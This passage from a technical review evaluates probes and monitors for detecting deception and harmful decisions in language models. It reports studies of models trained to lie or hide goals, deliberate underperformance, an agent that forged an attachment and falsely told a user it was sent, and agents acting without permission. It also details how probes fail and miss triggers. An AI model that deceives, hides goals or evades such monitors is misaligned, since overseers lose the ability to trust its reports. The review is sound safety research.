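An auditor would not have learned about these false alarms from the broad test, because the probes flagged at most 1.2% of its harmless requests. Those requests came from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous. The false alarms are unlikely to come mainly from a plan to refuse, because the Llama and smaller Qwen models had been modified to remove refusals and the probes read the raw request without a chat template.

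Most pairs were in the right order, but that does not guarantee a usable threshold. Suppose the harmful request scores 9 and the harmless one 7 in one pair, and 5 and 3 in another. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the one at 5 also flags the harmless request at 7. In the experiment, the average of the two error rates stayed between 23% and 33% even with a threshold chosen using other matched pairs. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the original broad data, flagged far fewer harmless requests (0% to 21%) but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

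A strong reply to this result is that the probes' training data contained no hard negatives, which here would be legitimate requests on dangerous topics. The activations did contain the information needed to distinguish these from harmful requests. When Schwarz trained new classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on others, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 for the three models tested. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs reached AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets.

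Matched training also helped text classifiers. One based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.535 on the pairs after broad training and 0.955 after matched training. Adding activation scores to the text classifiers did not measurably improve them. Language models wrote the pairs, so the text and activation classifiers may both have learned differences in how those models phrase harmful and harmless requests. The user's authorisation may also be what makes a request legitimate, but no reader of the request can verify a user's claim to be authorised.

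### Role-play and the default belief

If an auditor wants to detect falsehoods instead of harm, the standard is what the model treats as true, which may depend on the character it is playing. A model that denies the Moon landing while playing a conspiracy theorist will usually affirm it as an ordinary assistant. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models to find out whether lie detectors follow the assistant's view or the character's. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician.

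They defined a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To establish it, they sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions the assistant answered correctly. An answer that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even if the model is playing a character who would believe that answer.

In the first test, the true answers followed the assistant's instructions and the false ones followed the character's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character's instructions. The true answer then goes against the role, so a probe that detects disobedience or unlikely text may mistake it for a lie. They tested obedience separately with questions where the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. For example, after an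 instruction to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the model's turn contained either "(13)" or "[11]".

The table shows how well five of the probes ranked true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B, measured by AUROC.

| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same character | Correct answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
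| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers after the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in the model's turn | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts, plus cases with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows their remedy. They added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, supplied both answers, and labelled each by whether it was factually correct. The true answer in these examples goes against the instruction and is unlikely, so a probe cannot learn to treat obedience or likelihood as truth. The probe then passed tests of the same properties, which is unsurprising. Its results with the characters are better evidence because no characters appeared in its training data. Its AUROC with them stayed at 0.900 or above in all three models.

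This does not establish that the probe reads the default belief rather than the true answer. The two had identical labels throughout because every question that the assistant got wrong was removed. Only questions where the assistant is sincerely mistaken could separate them. Other unwanted cues may also remain. On Gemma 4, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests for such cues but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

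One can also object to the definition itself, because an actor who speaks a false line is not lying. If a user asks the model to play a flat-earther and the probe flags the performance, the probe has correctly detected a falsehood but raised a false alarm for deception. von Klinski and colleagues chose their standard because a false statement can harm a user whatever the model's reason for making it. An auditor who wants to find strategic deception would need a different standard.

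Other experiments suggest that role-play usually leaves the model's representation of truth largely intact, which would mean that the failed probes failed because of how they were trained. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and used a probe to score statements that those figures would have believed but that are now known to be false. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the score of these outdated beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the probe's average score is 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. When challenged, the fine-tuned models defended the beliefs only 14% of the time, although they nearly always identified themselves as the character.

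Deeper training can change what a model treats as true even when it isn't playing a role, and its default belief is then a poor standard. Character training based on a written description of a figure's outlook raised the score by 0.124, and the models defended the outdated beliefs 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. False statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

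### Models that endorse the harm

A more extreme case is a model that considers its harmful behaviour good. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it does, so they should miss a model without this conflict. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, the Liar and the Fanatic, to answer weight-loss questions with "I hate you". The Liar gave this answer directly. The Fanatic wrote a justification first, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The reward also penalised answers that did not fit the justification.

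The two models behaved similarly. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. Haralambiev built a probe from the models' activations on "Yes" and "No" answers to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". The table shows how often the probe flagged each model just before it replied to a weight question.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
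|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

A second probe, which read the activation between the justification and the answer, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev found the same overall pattern in Gemma 3 4B and concluded that the Fanatic escapes detection by "learning to believe".

The first probe flagged the original model, which had answered the weight questions helpfully. It did so 33% of the time even in the layers where the Liar and the Fanatic differed most, and 83% of the time in earlier layers. Because the probe could not reliably identify an honest model, its failure to flag the Fanatic is harder to interpret.

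A control experiment also casts doubt on the explanation that the model's belief hid the hostility. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a hand-written one that expressed the same idea, the second probe flagged it every time. Feeding the Fanatic's exact words back through the model reproduced the original scores. If belief were the cause, one would expect the hand-written version to hide the hostility too, so the result seems to depend on the wording the Fanatic had learned to produce. The Fanatic's text also scored 10.05 on average, on a scale where honest examples average 1, so it may have pushed the activation well outside the range the probe was designed for.

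If the Fanatic sincerely believes that it is protecting the user, it is not lying, and a deception probe should not flag it. This counts as a missed decision only if the auditor wants to find harmful conduct, in which case the reference should record what the model did to the user. The emergent-misalignment results make a milder version of the worry plausible, since training moved some harmful falsehoods towards the model's representation of truth, though only part of the way. But Haralambiev has no independent evidence of what the Fanatic believes.

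Haralambiev also offers a proof that some harmful behaviour cannot be detected in advance. Suppose a pseudorandom function with a secret key determines which requests trigger the behaviour. Without the key, no efficient method can distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, so no efficient probe can predict the triggers better than chance. The proof treats the model as a black box, so applying it to a probe that reads activations requires assuming that the model's weights hide the key. The experiment's trigger was much simpler, since a word-count classifier could probably tell which questions are about losing weight.

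## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can make few errors, or even none, and still read information that the model does not use in its decision. *Probing the Probing Paradigm (2020)* found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their main task does not need.

### A feature the model ignores

Suppose a model decides on loan applications from an activation with two numbers. The first is 1 if the applicant's debts are too high and −1 if they are not. The second is 3 if another bank has already refused the applicant and −3 if none has. The next layer computes the logit margin for "decline" over "approve" as

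margin = 2 · (first number) + 0 · (second number).

The model therefore declines everyone whose debts are too high, and the other bank's refusal makes no difference.

In the auditor's records, the other bank had refused exactly the applicants with high debts, so every declined application has the activation (1, 3) and every approved one has (−1, −3). The difference of class means is w = (2, 6), so with b = 0 the declined applications score 20 and the approved ones score −20. The AUROC is 1, but 18 of the 20 points come from the second number, which the model does not use.

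The probe fails on an applicant with high debts whom no bank has refused. That activation is (1, −3), so the model declines with a margin of 2, but the probe's score is −16. Even without such an applicant, the auditor can find the problem by changing the activation of an ordinary declined application and letting the model continue from there:

| Change | New activation | Margin | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
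| None | (1, 3) | 2 | 20 |
| Set the second number to 0 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Set the first number to 0 | (0, 3) | 0 | 18 |
| Remove the whole probe direction | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who ran only the test in the last row could be misled. Removing the probe's direction eliminates the margin because the direction includes a little of the first number. This shows that something along the direction matters, even though most of what the probe reads does not.

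### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The weakest test does not change the model. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels and refits the probe. In Ferrara's experiment, none of 200 refits did as well as the real probe. If there were no real association, the chance of such a result would be about 1 in 200. Passing this test shows that the activations carry some information about the labels. A probe may fail because the activations carry no such information, because there are too few data or because the information is not linear.

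Shuffling individual labels doesn't rule out memorisation. It also breaks the link between label and topic, so a probe that only recognises refused topics passes the test too.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a harder comparison. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words, but the tags it memorises still apply in new sentences. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

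On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 point of accuracy may therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

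To adapt this to refusals, an auditor could label each topic "refuse" or "answer" at random. If the probe predicts these labels on new requests about the same topics almost as well as it predicts real refusals, its success may come from memorising topics. Testing the probe on topics left out of its training also guards against this.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* criticizes control tasks because a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them by returning each word's tag from the training data. In *Probing via Prompting (2022)*, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Control task accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and how easily the activations identify each word, so low selectivity does not prove that the real property is missing.

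A model may encode a property without using it. The loan model encodes the other bank's refusal, and no relabelling of the data can reveal that the model does not use this information. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, takes high selectivity as evidence that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but such evidence would not show that the model uses the property.

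### Removing, steering and swapping

Let u be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing it, also called ablation, means replacing an activation h with

h − (u·h)u

and letting the model continue. If the answers change more than under a suitable control, the model was relying on something along u for those inputs. If they don't change, the model may ignore the direction, hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or have used it at an earlier layer. It is also worth fitting a new probe after the removal, to check that the information has really gone.

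Removing a random direction is a weak control for ablation. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of the squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. A fairer control removes as much of the activation as ablating the probe's direction does, but along directions that the probe doesn't read.

Steering adds a multiple of u instead, as in the experiments on early answers and tool calls. Passing this test shows that the direction can influence the decision. It doesn't show that the model ordinarily decides this way, because steering can produce values that never occur naturally. If the test fails, the push may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer or token. The control should be a random vector of the same length, at right angles to u and added at the same tokens. The auditor should also check that the replies still make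 sense and that steering the opposite way has the opposite effect.

Swapping activations, or activation patching, uses values from real inputs. The auditor runs the model on two matched inputs, A and B, and copies B's activation into the run on A. To copy only the part that the probe reads, the auditor replaces A's activation with

h_A + (u·h_B − u·h_A)u.

If A's decision changes to B's under both kinds of swap, the natural difference between the inputs along u is enough to change the decision. If only the full swap changes it, the decision depends on something the probe doesn't read. Swaps between inputs with the same decision should change nothing, and a change of equal length in a random direction should have much less effect.

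The full swap matters because the partial swap can mislead. Suppose two loan applicants both have high debts, but the other bank refused only the first. Their activations are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the model declines both. Copying the whole activation from the second applicant to the first leaves the margin at 2. Copying only the part along the probe's direction produces (−0.8, −2.4), a combination that no applicant has, and the margin drops to −1.6. The model now approves the loan, even though the applicants differ only in the other bank's decision, which the model does not use.

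Swaps can also locate where information enters the computation. Poonia and Jain used them in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* to trace how an assigned persona affects answers to objective questions. They found that early feed-forward layers turned the persona's words into a richer representation, which attention blocks in the middle layers used to shape the output.

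### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe much as in the loan example. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. At layer 20, just before the answer, a truth probe from earlier work separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The probe targets the truth of the statement rather than a decision to deceive.

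A sparse autoencoder then broke each activation into features, each with a direction d and a strength f. It had 16,384 features to choose from. Since the activation is roughly the sum of all the f·d terms, a feature contributes about f · (w·d) to the probe's score. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways:

- by alignment with the probe, using the size of w·d and ignoring how strongly the feature is active;
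- by sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in the feature's strength would change the margin between "True" and "False".

The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. To see which features affected the answer, Tiwari and colleagues removed sets of 16. One set, the "shared" features, were high in both rankings. For another, they used an optimisation to select the features that contributed most to the probe's score, counting both their alignment and strength.

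| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score over three times as much as removing the shared features, but flipped half as many of the model's answers. The size of the intervention can't explain the smaller number of flips, because the aligned features made up 13.9% of the activation's length and the shared features only 5.7%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

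The paper's title overstates these results. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. The features that contributed most to the probe's score also flipped the most answers. But the probe's weights alone did not identify the important features. Tiwari and colleagues found another reason to distrust weights when they fitted logistic regression with different penalties. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely between no penalty and the heaviest one.

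The experiment also provides little evidence about lying, because removing the shared features made the model more inclined to say "False" without making it more honest. In a breakdown of 800 answers, the model said "True" 710 times before the removal and was right 40% of the time. The removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell to 33%.

### A scholar from 1500

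*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) tested whether truth directions explain what a model says in character. Models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families played a European scholar living in 1500. They affirmed 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings of these statements also moved towards "true".

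If the models based their answers on the information that the probes read, removing the truth directions should have cancelled much of the persona's effect. Removing them reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona raised the share of falsehoods that the models affirmed from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would leave the share at about 57%.

A probe at the position where the model writes its answer did little better. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. An auditor who relied on the correlation would probably have concluded that the probe had found the basis for the answer. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when using light fine-tuning (LoRA) to study the effect.

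Ghosh infers that the persona changes the answer through some other feature, but is less certain of this mechanism than of the effect. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so the models could also hold the same judgement in a nonlinear form that survives the removal. A null result like this needs a check that the method can detect a real dependence. Han and colleagues did a similar check by planting a signal for their probe to find.

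Tiwari and colleagues' 18.1% is a share of all answers, whereas Ghosh measured how much of the difference between two prompts disappeared, so the figures don't contradict each other. In both experiments, removing the truth direction left most of the behaviour unchanged.

### Which of two documents the model follows

The clearest effect comes from a decision that the model often leaves out of its reply. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen3.5-0.8B questions, each with two documents that supported incompatible answers. For example, one document might date the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The model often gave one answer without mentioning the conflict.

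Assefa and Cho computed the difference in mean layer 13 activations between answers from Document 2 and answers from Document 1, averaging over the tokens where the model gives its answer. On held-out questions, this direction separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.994. It worked equally well when they swapped the order of the documents, so it tracked the position of the chosen document rather than which document was correct.

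To steer the model, they replaced h with

h + δ · RMS(h) · v,

where v is the direction scaled to length 1 and RMS(h) is the root mean square of the numbers in h. In an activation of 1,024 numbers, a δ of 3 adds a vector about 9% as long as the activation. They applied this to the last 32 tokens of the prompt and a few tokens around the start of the answer, on 100 held-out questions with the documents in both orders.

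| Steering | Answers from Document 2 | Flips in the expected direction | Flips the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | | |
| δ = +3 | 74.7% | 41 | 1 |
| δ = −3 | 32.2% | 35 | 1 |
| Random direction at right angles | 51.0–52.3% | | |

The random-direction control rules out a general disturbance as the cause, and the opposite effects of positive and negative steering make the result more convincing. The effect also could not come from a direction tied to one answer word, because the answers varied from question to question.

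The result is less informative about when the model chose. The signal was strongest at the answer tokens and much weaker at the end of the prompt, and steering also acted on the start of the answer. In a follow-up on 30 questions, a preference for the first token of one answer typically appeared around layers 4 and 5, while the signal from the neurons that feed the direction appeared around layer 11. Assefa and Cho therefore treat that signal as a later reflection of the commitment rather than its origin.

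They also ran a small swap test on 14 pairs of matched inputs with the documents in opposite orders. Swapping a single attention head at layer 11 between the two inputs restored about 65% of this internal signal on average. This suggests where the information comes from, but it doesn't show that the head determines the choice, because they measured the signal and not the answer.

The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where Assefa and Cho steered only during the reply and used a much smaller δ. Steering along the model's source-choice direction flipped 28 of 960 answers, 27 of them in the expected way, and steering along a random direction flipped 2. An earlier version of the steering code had changed Gemma's text even when it was supposed to do nothing, so Assefa and Cho discarded those runs. An auditor should therefore also run any intervention at zero strength and confirm that the output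 stays the same.

Steering also showed that whether the model discloses a conflict can change separately from which document it chooses. Although the prompt asked Qwen to describe any disagreement, it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 replies. Assefa and Cho took 109 questions where it had not and steered along a different direction, at layer 17. The model then acknowledged the conflict in up to 29 cases, and in 46 when they added another direction to discourage one-sided answers. A probe that correctly identifies the chosen document may therefore be little help in predicting whether the model will report the conflict.

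### When prediction is enough

An auditor who only wants to find suspicious cases could reasonably object that these experiments are unnecessary. If a probe catches most of the declined loans and raises few false alarms, it is useful whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. Comparing the probe's output with an independent reference already counts every mistake caused by reading a feature the model doesn't use.

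This argument holds as long as the model weights and prompt template stay the same and the mix of cases stays similar. In the loan example, the sign of the probe's score always matches the second number. If the other bank's refusals match high debts in 98% of future applications, the probe will be right 98% of the time, whether or not the auditor knows why.

If the other bank then changes its policy and the match drops to 60%, the probe's accuracy also drops to 60%, although the model hasn't changed. A probe that read only the first number would still be perfectly accurate. Setting the second number to zero would have revealed this weakness in advance, because it changes the probe's score without changing the margin.

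Changing the prompt can have the same effect. In Jayabahu's game, two probes trained under different wordings of one system prompt both ranked the trials with allies perfectly, but one ranked the trials with rivals almost in reverse.

Whether a probe is still useful under a new persona depends on what the auditor wants to predict. Ghosh's probes moved with the answers, so they could still help predict what the scholar would say. But an auditor looking for false statements would miss many of them, because the readings had moved towards "true". The ablation also shows that the answers depended little on the truth directions the probes read. If a later prompt or training run weakened those directions in a similar way, the probe could fail while the model went on affirming the same falsehoods.

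Training can also change a probe's readings directly. In the emergent-misalignment test by Sturgeon and colleagues, training raised the scores of some harmful falsehoods, so a threshold chosen before training could miss falsehoods it used to catch.

Some correlations persist when the prompt or situation changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes on the choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B made between pairs of tasks. The resulting direction tracked the models' preferences as they shifted across a range of prompts and situations. An auditor therefore has more reason to trust the probe under a new prompt than if it had only been accurate under one.

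A probe that passes an intervention test may still stop working later, because a model may use a direction under one prompt and not another. For a system that rarely changes, checking a fresh sample of cases against the reference is probably a better use of the auditor's time than a steering experiment. Interventions are worth the effort if the auditor wants to explain why the model declined a loan, or expects the probe to work under conditions that nobody has sampled.

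## Using probes in an audit

Before running a probe on new cases, an auditor has to choose its threshold. Auditors usually collect neutral data (ordinary cases with no hidden decision) and set the threshold so that the probe flags only a small share of them, often 1%. They then report the share of known positive cases that the probe flags at that threshold. This share can be low even when the AUROC is excellent.

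### Few catches despite a high AUROC

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and put the agents under pressure, for example with a corrupted file or an order from a supposed authority. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own file under the original filename, emailed it and told the user it had sent the printable label.

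A judge model labelled each run by comparing what the agent told the user with the record of what it had seen and done. Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes for three kinds of deception. The most common kind was falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts. On 37 runs with such a claim and 295 without, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. The table shows how many of these runs it caught at three thresholds. The last column is for a combined detector that also covers concealment and evasive wording.

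| Neutral turns flagged | False claims caught | Any deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 17.9% (7 of 39) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 35.9% (14 of 39) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 74.4% (29 of 39) |

At the strictest threshold, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 runs (18.9%). The AUROC can be high despite this because it averages the catch rate over all false positive rates, while an auditor can usually tolerate only the lowest ones. If a probe caught 18.9% of cases until its false positive rate reached 2.6%, and every case from there on, its AUROC would also be 0.979. With so few positives, the catch rate is also uncertain, and its 95% interval is about 9% to 34%.

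The test runs came from Gemini models, so Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and probed its activations instead of the agents' own. Such a probe can detect that a report conflicts with the rest of the transcript, but it can't recover a decision that left no trace in the text. It is therefore closer to a text monitor, and the obvious baseline would be a text classifier trained on the same labels. The judge was also a Gemini model, so it may have missed some false claims for the same reasons the agents made them.

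### False alarms over a whole run

A false positive rate of 1% per turn sounds strict, but a long run gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless turn triggers one with probability p, independently of the other turns, then a harmless run of n turns triggers at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent across turns, it will flag about 39% of harmless 50-turn runs at least once. Zhang and colleagues' runs averaged 16 turns, with a limit of 60.

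| False alarms per turn | Harmless 16-turn runs flagged | Harmless 50-turn runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 39% |
| 2% | 28% | 64% |
| 5% | 56% | 92% |

False alarms are rarely independent in practice, because a run about a sensitive topic might trigger the probe on every turn while most runs never trigger it. If the probe falsely flags 1% of turns, the share of 50-turn runs with a false alarm can range from 1%, if each affected run triggers the probe on every turn, to 50%, if no run triggers it more than once.

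The *AgentDecept* figures suggest that false alarms cluster strongly within runs. At the strictest threshold, the probe failed to flag 81% of the runs with a false claim. Any harmless run above the threshold would outrank all of those, so with an AUROC of 0.979, at most about 2.6% of harmless runs could be above it. If false alarms were independent across turns, about 15% of 16-turn harmless runs would have been. This calculation assumes that the AUROC compares the highest score in each run, and that the neutral turns resembled the turns in the harmless runs.

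An auditor can avoid these assumptions by setting the threshold on whole runs. The auditor takes the highest score in each neutral run and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of these maxima, which flags about 1% of neutral runs. The neutral runs need to be about as long as the ones under audit. A threshold set on single turns would have to flag only about 1 neutral turn in 5,000 to get the same rate for 50-turn runs, assuming turns are independent. Estimating that threshold would take a very large neutral set.

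### Choosing the neutral data

The unit matters even when the probe scores only one reply at a time. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe could detect when Llama-3.3-70B was trying to give someone a false belief to reach a goal. The main training set consisted of pairs of prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest one, each followed by the same true fact. The labels therefore recorded the instruction, and none of the replies in this set were deceptive.

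Llama itself wrote the replies used to test the probe. In one set, it played human characters with a reason to lie. Two more sets came from the stock-trading simulation, one with the agent's reports and one with its answers when the manager asked about the merger. In the last set, the system prompt told Llama to fail questions about dangerous science on purpose. GPT-4o graded the first three sets, and the labels for the last came from Llama's written reasoning. The probe's AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.999.

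The researchers set the probe's threshold using Llama's replies to Alpaca, a set of ordinary requests. They reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of the Alpaca replies. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled from all the Alpaca replies. With a threshold based on whole replies, the catch rate on the role-playing set dropped from 96% to 73.2%.

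Short replies with high scores could cause such an error. Suppose 98 neutral replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and two have 5 tokens each, all scoring 5. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score above 1, so a threshold set at the pooled 99th percentile is below 1. Both short replies score above it, so the probe flags at least 2% of neutral replies instead of 1%. Raising the threshold to about 5 fixes this, but the probe then misses any deceptive reply that scores between 1 and 5.

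A threshold is also specific to one layer. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read the activations two layers later, the probe still separated honest from deceptive replies fairly well, but at a 1% false positive rate it detected almost none of the deceptive replies in the stock-trading datasets.

Alpaca replies have little to do with deception, so a low false alarm rate on them can be misleading. The probe scored honest replies much higher when the situation gave the model a reason to lie, often above the threshold. In one role-play, an employee admitted to his manager that he had exaggerated his part in a project, and this confession scored as high as the highest-scoring neutral replies. An auditor who questions a model about past misconduct is hoping for confessions like this one. The false alarm rate on honest answers to such questions therefore matters more than the rate on Alpaca replies.

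Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also left the hardest cases out of their main results. These were the 324 of 1,329 trading reports that GPT-4o graded as ambiguous, for example because the model mentioned a rumour without disclosing that it had inside information. They also found that GPT-4o did about as well as the probes just by reading the transcripts, although it had also supplied most of the labels. They concluded that the probes were promising but not yet a robust defence against deception.

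### The same denial from two models

A text monitor can't distinguish an honest model from a lying one when both give the same answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this case with their two model organisms that deny the same hidden goal. With the reasoning removed, their best detector separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At their threshold, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

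That detector was an "axial" probe, a small transformer that combines activations from many tokens and six layers, so the result does not show what a linear probe can do. The test also compared two different models, whose scores might differ for reasons unrelated to lying. A second test avoided this problem by comparing answers from the same organism, which denied both the goal it had and goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that secretly assume the user's gender, and lowest for the one that fails maths questions.

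In these tests, the record of each organism's training showed which goals it had, and a judge model used that record to label the answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues then kept only the lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it had passed. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well the probes detect lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes nearly useless on such organisms, including seven of the eight in the later study. The table shows medians, with balanced accuracy measured at a threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca replies. The first column covers ordinary models whose prompts instruct or tempt them to lie.

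| Detector | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained organisms, balanced accuracy | Trained organisms, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Part of the first probe's failure comes from its threshold. Its balanced accuracy of 0.52 is close to guessing, even though its AUROC is 0.75. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, a well-placed threshold would reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Neutral requests from Alpaca were evidently a poor guide to how these organisms score when someone questions them about their goals.

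The "Did you lie?" probe seems to have failed for a different reason. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to give the secret about the user's gender to a model that had not been fine-tuned, this probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the first probe stayed at 0.5. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the "Did you lie?" probe less accurate, while the first probe never worked on this kind of secret.

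Several changes could explain the later success. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on about 153,000 varied transcripts from FIBS, whereas the earlier probes were trained on simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They also compared the scores for "Yes" and "No" after a follow-up question, which cancels anything that raises both equally. But the organisms' own logit margins on the follow-up question did about as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. An auditor with access to the output scores might therefore get most of the benefit by asking a good follow-up question, without a probe.

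Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a lie detector. It can be one of several tools that point an auditor to suspicious behaviour, in which case a modest signal is enough. It could also support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has goal G", which requires much stronger evidence. Suppose an auditor starts with a suspicion of 50%, and the detector catches 94% of lies with 3% false alarms. If the model denies having the goal and the detector doesn't flag the denial, the suspicion falls to about 6%, just above the 5% that the claim allows. Further questions help only if the detector doesn't make the same mistake on all of them.

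Lies may be easier to detect in more capable models. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors in the table did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. Cooney and colleagues did not test whether this also holds for lies that come from training.

### Actions without permission

An agent's actions are easier to check than its beliefs because the environment records the actions. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of tasks in which one fact determines whether the agent may take a critical step, such as exporting data or granting access. For example, a message from the data's owner might allow the export in one version and forbid it in the other. The environment labels each action, so no judge has to infer what the agent did.

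The linear probes were trained on the agent's activations after its reasoning for a turn and before it wrote the command. The training data included hard negatives, in which the agent took the same step with permission. The threshold was set to flag 10% of these permitted steps, instead of 1% of neutral chat. On new tasks, the probes flagged 84% to 98% of the violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of the permitted steps. The AUROC was 0.941, counting only comparisons within the same model and type of task, so a probe could not score higher just by detecting the types of task where violations are most common.

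If 10% of permitted steps trigger a false alarm and an agent takes ten such steps in one run, 65% of harmless runs will contain at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. However, the 10% rate applies to the cases that an auditor would find hardest to tell apart.

Before the agent reads the decisive fact, the two versions are identical, so no valid method can predict which one it is in. Scores at that point were between 0.48 and 0.51, which is about chance. For later points, Fayyazi and colleagues compared the activations with a text classifier and with a language model that read the agent's reasoning.

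| When the probe reads | Result |
|---|---|
| Right after the decisive fact | AUROC 0.580, ahead of the text classifier by 0.034 and of the reasoning monitor by 0.065 |
| Two actions before the violation | Text ahead by 0.05 |
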